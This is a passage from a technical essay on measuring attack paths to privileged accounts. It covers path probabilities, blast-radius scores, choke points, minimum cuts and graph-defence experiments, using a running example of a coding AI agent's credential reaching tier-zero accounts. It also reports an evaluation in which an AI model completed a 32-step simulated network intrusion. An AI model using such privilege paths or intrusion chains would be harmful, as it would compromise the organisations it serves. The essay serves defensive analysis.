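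Realistic probabilities are much harder to find. Guo and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic networks with two types of edge, one more likely to fail than the other. Ortalo and colleagues sorted attacks into four levels of difficulty, each ten times harder than the one before. They admitted that the assignments were "rather arbitrary", but argued that consistent weights matter more than accurate ones for following changes in one system, which was their aim. Idika and Bhargava considered it infeasible to obtain realistic probabilities in practice. A figure such as 0.031 is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a network than to predicting how often attacks will succeed.

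### Retries, alarms and shared causes

The agent's 0.031 assumes one try at each edge. An attacker who can try an edge k times succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

if the tries are independent and nobody notices the failures. With p = 0.5 and ten tries, this is 0.999. The chance of crossing all five edges is then 0.999 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.995. The agent's path has gone from unlikely to almost certain without any change in the graph.

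This result depends heavily on detection. If each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, an agent with ten tries per edge has a 62% chance of reaching T. If each failure has a 50% chance of doing so, the agent's chance of reaching T falls to 13%. A long path therefore protects a company mainly when someone is watching for failures along it.

Retries also don't help if the 0.5 stands for the analyst's uncertainty. The analyst might not know, for example, whether the operations administrator's key in the vault still works. If it has expired, every try will fail.

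Success at each step can depend on the same factor, such as the attacker's skill, which makes multiplying the probabilities misleading even for a single attempt. Suppose half of all attackers can cross every edge of a five-edge path and the other half can't cross any. Each edge has a success rate of 0.5, so the product is about 3%, but attackers complete the whole path half the time, 16 times as often. The product can therefore understate the worst case, however low each probability is.

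Ortalo and colleagues estimated the average effort an attacker needs, so they didn't have to choose a number of tries. In their model, the chance of completing a step after an amount of effort e is 1 − exp(−λe), where λ is higher for easier attacks. The average effort for the step is 1/λ, and an attacker who never gives up eventually succeeds. In the example, crossing an edge with a 0.5 chance of success takes two tries on average, so the agent needs an average of ten tries to reach T and the operations administrator needs two.

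Where paths branch, the average effort depends on how the attacker chooses among them. Ortalo and colleagues compared an attacker who can return to any option passed over earlier with one who never turns back. A new route can raise the estimated effort for the second attacker, who may choose it and get stuck on a long detour. This happened on the real network after a user gave everyone permission to edit his .rhosts file, which lists the people allowed to log in as him without a password. The change weakened the company's defenses but raised the estimated effort needed to reach the administrators' group.

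If the attacker can turn back, an additional route always lowers the estimate, as it should. But the researchers' program could calculate it only when there were few paths, and on many days there were too many paths.

### Combining several paths

With the second repository in place, the agent can reach T by two paths, each with a 1 in 32 chance of success. The paths share their last three edges, from the build account through the vault and the operations administrator to T, so if one of those edges fails, both paths fail. The probability that at least one path succeeds is therefore lower than it would be if the paths were independent, which is 1 − (31/32)², or 0.062.

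The two paths use seven edges in total, which gives 128 equally likely combinations of working and failed edges. The agent can reach T in seven of them, so its exact chance is 7/128, or about 0.055.

The difference is small with two repositories but grows quickly. With 100 such repositories, treating the paths as independent gives a probability of 0.96, but the true figure cannot exceed 0.125, the chance of crossing the last three edges.

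Mathematicians call the exact figure two-terminal network reliability, the probability that one node can reach another when each edge works or fails independently. To calculate it directly, a program adds up the probabilities of every combination of working and failed edges in which a path exists. A graph with m edges has 2^m combinations, so the original example, with 15 edges, has 32,768.

For graphs in general, there is probably no efficient way to calculate the exact probability that at least one path succeeds. *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (Valiant, 1979) showed that this and many other counting problems are #P-hard, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete problems. *The Complexity of Reliability Computations in Planar and Acyclic Graphs* (Provan, 1986) proved that the problem remains #P-hard even for graphs that have no cycles, can be drawn on paper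 without crossing edges, and have at most three edges at each node.

The probability is easier to approximate than to compute exactly. A program can pick a random set of working edges many times and record how often a path exists. This works well for the agent's chance of 1 in 32, but would take far too long for a chance of one in a trillion. In August 2026, Feng, Fu and Guo described the first methods for general graphs that stay efficient even when the probability is tiny, in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*. For directed graphs, the running time grows roughly with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of edges. The algorithm starts with the nodes that are easiest to reach and reuses that work to estimate the chances of reaching the others.

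This removes a computational obstacle, but the result still depends on the edge probabilities and on the assumption that edges fail independently, which are the larger sources of error for most attack-path graphs. Security teams seldom care about a one-in-a-trillion path, and ordinary simulation can handle the likely ones.

### The Blast-Radius Estimate

Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, combine probability and blast radius in a single percentage for a whole network, the Blast-Radius Estimate. It is supposed to be the percentage of assets that an average attack would compromise. In their graph, nodes are machines and other assets, and an edge means that one asset can connect to a service on another. Both work for ColorTokens, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated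 segments.

An adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every asset, with a 1 wherever an edge exists. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts the two-step routes between each pair, and each further multiplication adds a step. Tyagi and Murugesan use a second matrix, W, which replaces each 1 with the chance that an attacker can use the connection to take control. Remote desktop access gets a high value and a database connection a low one. When several routes lead to the same asset, they combine the chances as if the routes were independent:

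1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

The method assumes that an attacker can compromise any asset directly connected to the starting point with certainty. Each later round extends the routes by one hop, using the probabilities in W, and combines the result with the previous matrix. After the chosen number of rounds, the estimate is the average of all the matrix entries, including those that treat each asset as certain to compromise itself.

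In the paper's example, a web server and an application server can connect to each other, and the application server can also connect to a database. With a limit of two hops, an attacker who starts on the web server has a 0.3 chance of reaching the database. The entries add up to 6.3, and dividing by nine gives an estimate of 70%.

The results behind that average vary widely by starting point. An attacker who starts on the application server compromises all three assets (100%), one who starts on the web server compromises 77% on average, and one who starts on the database compromises only the database (33%). Adding seven machines with no connections would lower the average to 13%, although an attacker on the application server could still compromise the same three assets. A company assessing an agent's credential already knows the starting point, so it should use the row for that credential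 rather than the average over all rows.

The calculation also wrongly treats one route as several independent ones. The only route from the web server to the database goes through the application server, so raising the hop limit shouldn't change the probability much. But each round combines that route with itself, so the probability rises from 0.30 with a limit of two hops to 0.51 with three and 0.66 with four. The paper claims to prove an upper bound on these values, but the bound for this pair at three hops is 0.30, so the paper's own example contradicts the proof.

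The rising numbers exactly match the retry formula for one, two and three tries at an edge with a 0.3 chance of success. The hop limit therefore also implicitly sets the number of retries. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the probability of success approaches 1 for every pair with a usable route, and the estimate becomes a reachability count.

A second example in the paper doesn't follow the rule about the first hop. It multiplies 0.1 by 0.2 to give a workstation a 0.02 chance of reaching a database through a web server. The rule sets the probability of the first hop to 1, so the answer should be 0.2.

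Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that routes may not be independent, for example when an attacker uses one stolen credential on all of them. They suggest then using only the most promising of the routes that a round adds. This wouldn't stop the repeated counting, because each round would still combine its result with the previous matrix as if the two were independent. The calculated chance of getting from the web server to the database would still rise from 0.30 to 0.51 with a third hop. To keep it at 0.30, the calculation would have to take the larger of the two values in that step as well.

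## Choke points and how concentrated the paths are

A security team that finds hundreds of paths to tier zero has to decide which permission to remove first. Most tools help by looking for choke points, the edges or nodes that many of these paths pass through. Choke points can be scored in several ways, and the choice of method can change which repair seems worth making.

SpecterOps uses the term "choke point" for both edges and nodes. In its glossary, the company uses it for edges and compares a choke point to the driveway of a house. *Attack Path Management*, its online guide, uses it for a developer's computer, which is a node. The difference matters for repairs because a company can remove the edge from the build account to the vault by taking away one permission, but removing the build account itself would leave it with no builds.

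Cyentia Institute's *Visualizing the Value of Attack Path Choke Points for Prioritization* defines choke points as entities where multiple attack paths converge, and reports that about 2% of a typical organisation's security exposures lie on them. Such percentages depend on how choke points are defined. In the example company, five of the 15 edges lie on paths from more than one principal, but only one lies on the paths of all ten exposed principals.

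### Counting who can pass

In *System and Method for Continuous Collection, Analysis and Reporting of Attack Paths*, a patent held by SpecterOps, Robbins, Vazarkar and Hopper (2022) explain their method with the example of defending Manhattan. Attackers could start on any road in the United States, but they have to enter the island by a bridge or tunnel, so defenders should start with the crossing that gives the most people access. The inventors choose the Lincoln Tunnel because, they say, it connects 99% of the country to Manhattan.

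The program lists every direct link into tier zero on a computer network, then searches backwards from each link to find the share of assets that can use it. In the patent's illustration, 70% of the assets can use one link and 30% the other, so the program selects the first as the choke point.

The example company has only one direct link into tier zero, from the operations administrator (O) to the identity administrator (T). Ten of the 11 principals outside tier zero (91%) can use it. If the operations administrator needs that right, the list has no other fix. Moving O into tier zero could give the team more options. The direct links would then be the one from the vault (V), which eight principals can use, and the one from E7, which only E7 can use.

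Ngo describes the patent's score more broadly, as covering every edge from which an attacker can continue to tier zero. The score of an edge from u to v is the number of nodes that can reach u. If the analyst counts only principals, including u if it is one, the scores in the example are:

- 10 for O to T
- 8 for V to O, and for the build account (B) to V
- 7 for the coding agent (A) to the repository (R), and for R to B
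- 1 for E7 to O, and for each of the six employees' edges to A

Loops can inflate this score. Suppose the operations administrator also manages the vault, which adds an edge from O to V. Both O and E7 can now reach the vault, so the score of the edge from V to O rises from 8 to 10. But neither needs the key in the vault to control O's account, because O already has the account and E7 can reset its password. Removing the key would still cut off only eight principals.

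The search also has to stop at tier zero. If the graph includes T's own edges, all 12 edges that lead towards T score 10, so they can't be ranked.

### Counting paths instead of principals

According to Ngo, the free tools GoodHound and PlumHound use BloodHound's data to count how many of the shortest paths to tier zero cross each edge. These counts equal the upstream scores in the original example, where nobody has a second path.

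The counts differ when a principal has more than one route. If E7 could also instruct the agent, E7's shortest path would still be the two-edge route through the password reset. The tools would count only that path, not the longer one through the agent. The edge from E7 to O would keep its score of 1, although removing it would no longer cut E7 off from T.

Yumeng Zhang, Max Ward and Hung Nguyen proposed another metric in *Rethinking Attack Path Management* (2025). Ngo, whose doctoral work Nguyen supervised, summarises it in two ways. In one summary, choke points are the locations through which most paths to high-value targets pass. In the other, an edge's score is the number of nodes that can reach tier zero through it, which is close to the BloodHound score.

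The two versions can give different results. For the second code repository in the earlier example, the edge from V to O lies on 15 of the 17 paths (88%), but only eight of the ten exposed principals (80%) can use it. In the University of Adelaide's *Smarter protection against hackers* (2025), Zhang objects that current tools oversimplify the problem by listing only the shortest paths. That suggests including longer paths in the metric, but it doesn't settle whether to count paths or nodes.

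Betweenness centrality, a general measure from network science, also uses shortest paths. For an edge e, it is

Σ σ(s,t,e) / σ(s,t), over all pairs of different nodes s and t with a path from s to t

where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t and σ(s,t,e) is the number of those that cross e. If two equally short routes connect a pair, an edge on only one of them gets half a point for that pair. The same formula works for nodes.

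dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, used betweenness to find the best places to break a chain of attack steps on a synthetic Active Directory network. It selected two steps: the DCSync attack and logging in with a forged certificate. dos Santos presents the results as an illustration from a single run.

Ordinary betweenness is a poor guide to protecting tier zero because it counts paths between every pair of nodes, including pairs unrelated to tier zero. In the example, the edge from the agent to the repository has the highest value, 49, because seven nodes can reach its start and seven are reachable from its end. The edge from O to T is the only one whose removal would protect T from everyone, but its value is only 12, the same as that of the edge from O to the backups. An analyst can correct this by counting only pairs that start at a principal and end in tier zero.

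### Counting who must pass

The patent's score counts everyone who can use a link, including those who have another route, but repairing the link only stops those who don't. Similarly, closing the Lincoln Tunnel wouldn't keep 99% of the country out of Manhattan, because drivers could take the Holland Tunnel or the George Washington Bridge.

Robbins and colleagues write that fixing a choke point removes the risk from the faulty settings of the assets connected to it, but this holds only if those assets have no other way in. The two groups in their illustration need not overlap, because their shares of 70% and 30% add up to 100%. In a real network, many accounts can use several links.

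The SpecterOps glossary has a similar problem. It defines any edge into tier zero as a choke point that an attacker "must abuse" to compromise a tier-zero object. An attacker who starts outside tier zero must use at least one of these edges, but if there are several, the attacker may not need any particular one.

A program can count the principals that must use an edge by deleting the edge, repeating the backward search from tier zero, and counting the principals that no longer have a path. Testing every edge this way takes one search per edge. A faster method uses dominators, which in graph theory are the points that every route from a given start must pass through. In the original example, the deletion test gives the same numbers as the upstream score because no principal has a second route.

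A minimum cut extends the test from one edge to the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from the chosen starting points to the target. Standard algorithms can find it efficiently. Its size equals the largest number of paths from the starting points to the target that share no edges.

The minimum cut for the ten exposed principals is the edge from O to T. If the operations administrator needs that right, no cut can protect T from all ten. To protect T from the other nine, the company must remove the edge from E7 to O and either the edge from V to O or the edge from B to V.

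One repair can remove several edges. If the six employees can instruct the agent because they all belong to one group, a single change to the group's rights would remove six edges. Finding the fewest repairs can then be much harder than finding the fewest edges. Ngo cites a 2002 proof by Sheyner and colleagues that a related problem, choosing the fewest exploits to remove so that no attack path remains, is NP-complete.

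A minimum cut also gives little information about how much a partial repair would help. Suppose 1,000 principals depend on one shared edge into tier zero, and 49 others each have an edge of their own. The minimum cut contains 50 edges, but removing only the shared edge would cut off 1,000 of the 1,049 principals, or 95%.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration can be defined as the share of exposed principals that lose every path to tier zero when the company removes the best k edges:

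C(k) = (the most principals that removing k edges can cut off) / (the number of exposed principals)

In the example, C(1) is 10 out of 10, because removing the edge from O to T cuts everyone off. If that edge has to stay, the best single removal is either V to O or B to V, and C(1) is 8 out of 10. The best pair to remove is V to O and E7 to O, which gives 9 out of 10. Further removals don't help, because the operations administrator always keeps a path.

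The example has few enough edges to check every combination, but a large network has too many. According to Ngo, the general problem of removing edges to minimise the number of low-privilege nodes that can reach tier zero is NP-hard. Researchers have developed algorithms that find good solutions within a fixed budget. Heat-ray instead used a sparsest cut, which weighs the effort of removing edges against the separation it achieves.

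### One missing edge

All of these calculations depend on the graph being complete. Suppose the company's certificate service has a faulty setting that lets the build account request a login certificate in the identity administrator's name. This creates an edge from B to T. If the data collection software doesn't examine certificates, the graph will be missing that edge.

Gaps like this are realistic. According to SpecterOps, BloodHound didn't cover certificate services when it first came out, and the company still plans to add SCCM and Intune, which manage computers and other devices. Microsoft warns that the paths its attack path tool shows may not be fully representative if users lack licenses for some of the systems involved or haven't fully defined their critical assets.

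The table compares the scores of the main edges. The upstream scores and shortest-path counts are for the true graph, which includes the edge from B to T.

| Edge | Principals upstream | Shortest paths to T | Principals cut off by removal, collected graph | Principals cut off by removal, true graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O to T | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| V to O | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B to V | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
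| B to T | 8 | 8 | not in the graph | 0 |
| R to B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A to R | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| E7 to O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upstream score of the edge from V to O is 8 with or without the missing edge. But removing the V-to-O edge from the true graph cuts nobody off, because the eight principals can still reach the build account, which can request the certificate. Removing the edge from O to T cuts off two principals in the true graph, compared with ten when the missing edge is left out. The upstream score therefore counts every principal that can use an edge, including those that have another route.

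The shortest-path count does better on these edges, but it scores the new edge 8 even though removing that edge alone cuts nobody off, because the longer route through the vault remains. Testing each removal gives the right answer for the true graph, but the team has only the collected graph, where the test shows all ten principals losing their paths.

Ten principals can reach T in both graphs, so an exposure figure can be correct even when the recommended repair is almost worthless. Missing edges can only hide paths, so if every edge in the collected graph is real, the number of principals it shows as still exposed after a repair is a minimum. Here that minimum is zero, and the true number is eight.

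Removing a permission that an AI agent's credential holds directly is safer than removing an edge several steps away, if the agent can do its work without that permission. If the company takes away the agent's right to change the repository, the agent can no longer reach the build account that way, so any edges missing from the graph further along that path no longer matter. Only a missing edge from the agent itself, or from something it can still reach, such as the ticket system, could give it another route.

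### Two readings of high concentration

High concentration can help a defender. If all ten exposed principals depend on one unnecessary right to reach tier zero, the company can block them all by removing that right. Robbins (2021), in *Why Choke-Point Analysis Is Essential in Active Directory Security*, argues that teams should begin with the choke points because removing individual paths achieves little when attackers have alternatives.

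It can also mean that the company has a single point of failure. If the operations administrator's right has to stay, the security of T depends on one account, and an attacker who steals that account's credential can skip the rest of the path. The company can put an alarm or an approval step there to cover all ten exposed principals, but if that control fails, none of the ten is covered.

Some companies create this concentration deliberately, by making all administrators go through one well-guarded login service. The same value of C(1) could result from that design or from an accident nobody has noticed. To tell them apart, an analyst has to know whether the edge is necessary and how well the company protects it.

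Low concentration isn't reassuring either, because it can mean that attackers have many separate routes. Concentration can also fall when security improves. Suppose the edge from O to T has to stay, and the company removes the agent's right to change the repository. The number of exposed principals falls from ten to three, and C(1) falls from 80% to 33% because the remaining three don't share a removable edge. Concentration is useful for planning repairs, but judging security also requires the number of exposed principals.

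### Ranked lists and the order of repairs

Tools usually list choke points from highest score to lowest. If the edge from O to T cannot be removed, the next four upstream scores are 8, 8, 7 and 7. They add up to 30, but removing all four edges cuts off only eight principals, because the edges lie one after another on the same route. Removing the best pair of edges cuts off nine, and that pair includes the edge from E7 to O, which has a score of only 1.

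One way to handle overlap is to rank each repair by what it adds to the repairs already chosen. *Chokepoint Finder MCP Server* (tarhou, 2026) describes a small community tool that does this and also blocks changes it can't confirm are safe. If the goal is to break as many paths as possible, a standard mathematical result guarantees that this approach breaks at least 63% as many paths as the best set of repairs of the same size.

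The guarantee doesn't apply to the number of principals cut off, because a repair may cut off no one until the company makes a second one. In the true graph, the best first removal is A to R or R to B, either of which cuts off seven principals. The best second removal is O to T, which brings the total to nine. But removing O to T and B to T instead would cut off all ten.

The company may also be unable to remove some edges near the top of a list. *Adaptive Wizard for Removing Cross-Tier Misconfigurations in Active Directory*, by Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, describes how security staff often propose an edge to remove and IT staff then check whether the change is safe. To reduce the number of rounds, their program shows the IT administrator a whole attack path, and the administrator chooses which edge to remove. In the example, it might show the path from E1 to T. The administrator could keep the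 right over T and delete the key from the vault, and the program would then look for another path.

Defenders of ranked lists can reply that teams don't have to work from an old list. Robbins and colleagues designed their system to recalculate scores continuously, and SpecterOps describes an analysis that repeats as new data arrives. Teams can fix a finding or formally accept the risk, then continue with the updated results.

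Recalculating the list after each removal works well in the example. If the edge from O to T has to stay and the team removes V to O, the other edges on that route no longer lead to T and drop off the list. E7 to O moves up, and removing it completes the best pair. Recalculation also helps with the missing edge, if the collector eventually finds it. If the team has already removed O to T, B to T tops the updated list with a score of 8, and removing it cuts off the remaining eight principals. The team has then made two changes, which is the size of the minimum cut.

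The approach is less convincing when a team may have to stop partway. Suppose the agent can change 50 repositories, the build account runs the code in all of them, and the company can't change the build account or anything after it. Each of the 50 edges from the agent to a repository has an upstream score of 7, but removing the first 49 cuts nobody off. A team with time for only ten changes would achieve more by removing E7's right to reset the operations administrator's password, although its score is 1. The team could see this before starting if the list also showed how many principals each removal would cut off immediately.

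## Controlled experiments on graphs and with attackers

Fixing the highest-ranked choke point first can waste a limited repair budget. Researchers at the University of Adelaide have measured this waste by blocking edges on computer-generated Active Directory graphs and calculating how well a simulated attacker could still do. The attacker is a formula or a program that picks the best remaining path.

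### Blocking edges to lengthen paths

In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) set up a two-move game. The defender first blocks a limited number of edges, called the budget. The attacker, who knows which edges are blocked, then starts from a random entry account and takes the shortest remaining path. The researchers assumed that each hop succeeds 95% of the time.

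The experiment used a graph of a network with 2,000 computers. The graph had 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, but only 339 nodes had a path to the domain administrator, the most powerful account. In each of ten trials, the researchers chose five entry accounts at random and made about 20% of the edges blockable. When the defender could block up to ten edges, the best possible plan reduced the attacker's average chance of success to 31%. A greedy plan, which always blocks whichever edge helps most at that moment, left it at 48% and matched the best plan in only one trial.

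The greedy plan did badly because several routes were equally short. Blocking only one of them achieves nothing, as with the 50 repositories in the earlier example, so the greedy method uses its budget elsewhere.

Most of the benefit must have come from cutting accounts off completely, although the aim was to lengthen paths. Attack paths in these graphs are short, but an average of 31% would have required paths of about 23 hops if all five accounts had kept a path.

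When the researchers removed four nodes to eliminate loops from the graph, the greedy plan matched the best one in all ten trials, and both left the attacker a 45% chance of success. Removing nodes can't help an attacker, so the rise from 31% to 45% probably reflects different random choices of entry accounts and blockable edges. That rise is almost as large as the gap between the greedy and best plans in the first experiment, so comparisons between methods in the same setting are more reliable than comparisons between settings.

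In 2022, Guo and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker can choose among 20 entry accounts and takes the path most likely to succeed. They assumed that edges based on login sessions fail 20% of the time and all other edges fail 5% of the time. The table shows the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials.

| Graph | Greedy, 5 edges | Best plan, 5 edges | Greedy, 10 edges | Best plan, 10 edges |
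|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 edges | 52.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 edges | 37.6% | 37.3% | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| 3,015 nodes, 12,775 edges | 44.8% | 40.9% | 44.8% | 31.5% |

On two of the three graphs, going from five edges to ten did not help the greedy method, but it substantially reduced the attacker's chances under the best plan. The researchers suggest counting each edge as an hour of an administrator's time, so ten edges would take little more than a working day. A team that can make only a few changes has good reason to choose them together rather than one at a time.

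The defender could also block edges at random, with the attacker knowing only the probabilities. On the largest graph, with a budget of ten, this reduced the attacker's chance of success from 11.7% to 2.3%. A company couldn't easily revoke and restore permissions at random, but blocking can also mean monitoring an edge, and a company could move its monitoring around.

The 2021 paper proved that finding the best plan is W[1]-hard in the budget size, even if no path exceeds a fixed length. This is strong evidence that a small budget and short paths aren't enough to guarantee a fast solution. The 2022 paper proved that its version of the problem is NP-hard under the same limit on path length, whether or not the defender blocks at random.

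Even so, one of the 2022 programs found the best fixed plan in about a tenth of a second or less on all three graphs. Few nodes in these graphs have more than one useful outgoing edge, so the program can treat each stretch without a branch as a single edge, which makes the problem much smaller. Another exact method, which relied on the graph's general similarity to a tree, took more than four hours on the largest graph with a budget of five.

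### Protecting one metric at the expense of another

Zhang, Ward and Nguyen (2024) treated exposure as the quantity to minimize, looking for the edges to remove so that the fewest low-privilege accounts could reach the domain administrator. According to Ngo, their program can return a usable plan whenever the user stops it.

Ngo's own experiments optimise a defence for one metric and then measure it by another. The defender places honeypots, which are decoys that stop an attacker who touches them. One simulated attacker can't recognise honeypots and picks a shortest path at random, so the defender tries to minimise the number of shortest paths without a honeypot. The other attacker recognises every honeypot and goes around it, so the defender has to cut entry accounts off completely. The metric for this attacker is a form of exposure.

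Ngo placed ten honeypots on each graph and averaged the results over ten trials, each with 50 entry accounts. Lower figures are better for the defender.

| Nodes in graph | Plan for shortest paths: paths left open | Plan for shortest paths: accounts still exposed | Plan for exposure: paths left open | Plan for exposure: accounts still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 | 23% | 68% | 31% | 35% |
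| 1,624 | 14% | 96% | 49% | 67% |
| 3,123 | 14% | 99% | 47% | 61% |
| 13,834 | 55% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| 137,315 | 60% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

On the graph with 3,123 nodes, the plan for covering shortest paths covered 86% of them but cut off only 1% of the entry accounts. On the largest graph, ten honeypots covered 40% of the shortest paths but cut off no entry accounts, because every account could still reach the domain administrator by another route. A team that reported only the share of paths covered would therefore overstate its progress.

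These results show a tradeoff because ten honeypots placed to improve one metric could have improved the other more if placed differently. Neither metric could get worse than it was before the defender acted, since a honeypot in this model can only take paths away from the attacker. A plan that gave both attackers equal weight was a good compromise on some graphs. On a graph with 1,624 nodes, it left 17% of the paths open and 79% of the accounts exposed.

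Ngo also tried greedy placement, which covered shortest paths almost as well as the best plan, leaving 15.5% open instead of 14.4% on the graph with 3,123 nodes. It was much worse at cutting off accounts, leaving 77% exposed instead of 61%. This fits the guarantee for greedy repairs, which applies to paths but not accounts.

### Plans for a graph that keeps changing

People log in and out all day, so a plan based on one snapshot may not suit the graph an hour later. Ngo tested this on a synthetic network with 500 computers and 72 users as entry accounts. Each possible login session had a 50% chance of appearing in a snapshot. Ngo made plans from some of these snapshots and tested them on 100,000 others.

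A plan that was optimal for one snapshot cut off an average of 2.8% of the users in later snapshots, or about two of the 72. A plan made from ten random snapshots cut off about seven users, and one made from 50 cut off eight, the best possible result. Most of the improvement in exposure therefore came from the first ten snapshots, which a company could collect without any new theory. The one-snapshot plan left 80% of shortest paths open, and the best plan left 73% open.

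Ngo studied 102 days of login records from an unnamed organisation with 270 users and found that real sessions are not independent random events. Sessions were more common during working hours, and a typical employee's session lasted about eight hours. Almost two thirds of the sessions followed a pattern that closely matched that of at least one other session. Throughout the period, people kept logging in to computers they hadn't used before.

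Ngo then added these real sessions to a synthetic network, made plans from about the first ten days and tested them on the following weeks. With ten honeypots, the attacker's average success rate was 5.8%. In the coin-flip experiment, the rate was 84% under a plan for the same mix of attackers. Ngo attributes the high figure to the number of sessions, about 36,000 in each random snapshot. The real organisation had 1,015 distinct user-computer pairs over 102 days. The networks and other settings also differed, but a crude assumption about logins can make a network look almost impossible to defend.

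The attacker tended to succeed more often when more sessions were open (a correlation of 0.59). A company that collects its graph at night could therefore get a more reassuring result than one that collects it in the morning. The plans also did worse during a burst of new logins in the sixth week. Ngo suspects these logins created rare links that earlier snapshots hadn't captured.

A patient attacker can use a path that no snapshot contains. Suppose a user who administers a server leaves a session open on a shared computer at nine. The session ends before noon, when a domain administrator logs in to the server. An intruder can take over the user's account at nine, get into the server and wait for the domain administrator. A snapshot taken at nine or at noon would show only half of the path. Combining the day's snapshots into one graph would show the whole path, but it would also show false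 paths where logins happened in the opposite order.

Ngo modelled such paths by placing login records from the unnamed organisation and Los Alamos National Laboratory on synthetic networks. The aim was to position decoys to give defenders as much time as possible between the first alarm and the loss of the domain administrator's account. The number of decoys was 1.5 times the minimum needed to cover every path. In the worst case for the defender, the best methods gave an average warning of 1.7 to 5.3 time units, with snapshots an hour apart. A faster attacker can't make an administrator log in sooner but can shorten the other steps, and the warning is useful only if someone responds to it.

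### Asking administrators what to remove

Most of these experiments assume that the defender already knows which edges can be removed. Ngo and colleagues designed a wizard that lets an administrator decide this, one attack path at a time. They counted how many questions the administrator had to answer to cut every path from the lowest tier to tier zero.

On nine synthetic graphs with 1,047 to 10,070 nodes, the wizard needed 3.6 to 4.6 questions on average. The minimum cut in these graphs contained three or four edges, so the administrator made at most about 1.5 times as many changes as necessary. Changing the method for choosing the next path usually changed the average by less than a tenth of a question.

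A graph from a real organisation, with 125,444 nodes, 1,195,432 edges and a minimum cut of eight edges, took more work. With a limit of 30 questions, the wizard needed an average of 18.6, or 2.3 times the minimum. This is still encouraging for a graph of that size, but the synthetic graphs would have given too optimistic an estimate. Ngo also had to guess each node's tier, partly from machine names, because the organisation's own rules were confidential.

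A program answered these questions in place of administrators. It chose an edge at random, favouring those with a higher score for being safe to remove. It always removed an edge, whereas a real administrator might answer that the company needs every edge on the path. Ngo argues that a list of options encourages more careful decisions than asking about one edge at a time, but only a trial with real administrators could confirm that.

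### What the synthetic graphs assume

Few organisations publish their attack-path graphs, which would be very useful to an intruder, so researchers use synthetic ones. The results then depend heavily on the program that generates the graphs.

DBCreator, one of these programs, was made by BloodHound's developers and lets researchers set little more than the number of computers and users. Its graphs look like trees. In one with 500 computers, only 12 of the nodes that led to the domain administrator had more than one way forward. Guo and colleagues argued in 2021 that real networks have this shape too, because companies are advised to organise Active Directory by department. But in 2022 they found that a graph from another generator, ADSimulator, was harder to solve than DBCreator graphs two and four times its size, because it was less like a tree. The fast methods may slow down on real networks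 if those are even less tree-like.

ADSynth, which Ngo used for the wizard, builds a network that follows Microsoft's tier model, then adds edges that violate it. In the main experiments, Ngo left 5% of the nodes without a clear tier, and the attack paths ran through them. This is a sensible way to compare repair methods, but it can't show how exposed real companies are, because the researcher decides how many violations to add.

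The edge-blocking experiments also include only three types of edge: administrative rights, group memberships and login sessions. An AI agent's most dangerous connections may be of other types. These graphs would omit the coding agent's steps through the repository, the build account and the vault in the example company. The finding that substitutes defeat a greedy plan depends only on the shape of the graph, so it should apply to agents as well, but the percentages may not.

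### From calculated attackers to real ones

An attacker who always follows the shortest path is easy to predict. In *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization*, Goel (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated attacker against many defensive plans at once. As Ngo describes the model, any edge can fail, and the attacker then tries others. Goel proved that finding the best defence in this setting is #P-hard and used an evolutionary search to look for good ones. Training against this attacker produced better defences than Goel's earlier method. But the attacker learned on the same kind of synthetic graph that the defence protects, so the result can't show whether real intruders behave the same way.

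Real login data removes part of this problem because the connections between machines are real, even if the attacks are simulated. In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) used three authentication graphs from Microsoft and Los Alamos, which record logins between machines. They simulated many attacks on these graphs, with several strategies for choosing the next machine, and estimated a network's vulnerability from its layout, the distribution of credentials and the machine where the attack began.

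*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compared 18 metrics with the time attackers took to break into a system in 34 successful attacks, using data from an international cyber defence exercise. All 18 metrics used scores from CVSS, a standard for rating the severity of software flaws. The scores alone did not accurately predict the time. Metrics that used more of the data did better than those based only on a system's weakest point.

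That result is a reason not to rely on a single worst flaw, but it is only indirect evidence about attack-path metrics, because CVSS rates flaws in software, while exposure and blast radius depend on how accounts and machines connect. An exercise could test those metrics by having the same attackers target several networks that differ in path length or exposure, then comparing the results.

AI agents could make such tests cheaper, because researchers can run the agents repeatedly on identical networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, has built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, an AI model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance, but both results show that an automated attacker can complete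 a chain this long.

Guo and colleagues assumed in 2021 that an attacker has a 95% chance of success at each hop, which gives a 19% chance of completing 32 steps. At that rate, three successes in ten attempts would not be surprising, but six or more would happen less than 1% of the time. To succeed 60% of the time, an attacker would need an average success rate of 98.4% per step. The comparison is rough, because a step in the simulation need not correspond to an edge in a graph, and an agent may be able to retry a failed step. Still, anyone who relies on path length for protection should check the result with a per-step success rate much higher than 95%.

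The simulated network had no active defenders, so no one stopped an agent that made noisy mistakes. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each step, independently of the other steps, an attacker who would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish only about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance per step, the attacker would finish 43% of the time.

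## Measurements from working organisations

Many of the published exposure figures for real organisations come from companies that sell software for closing attack paths.

### One network in March 2007

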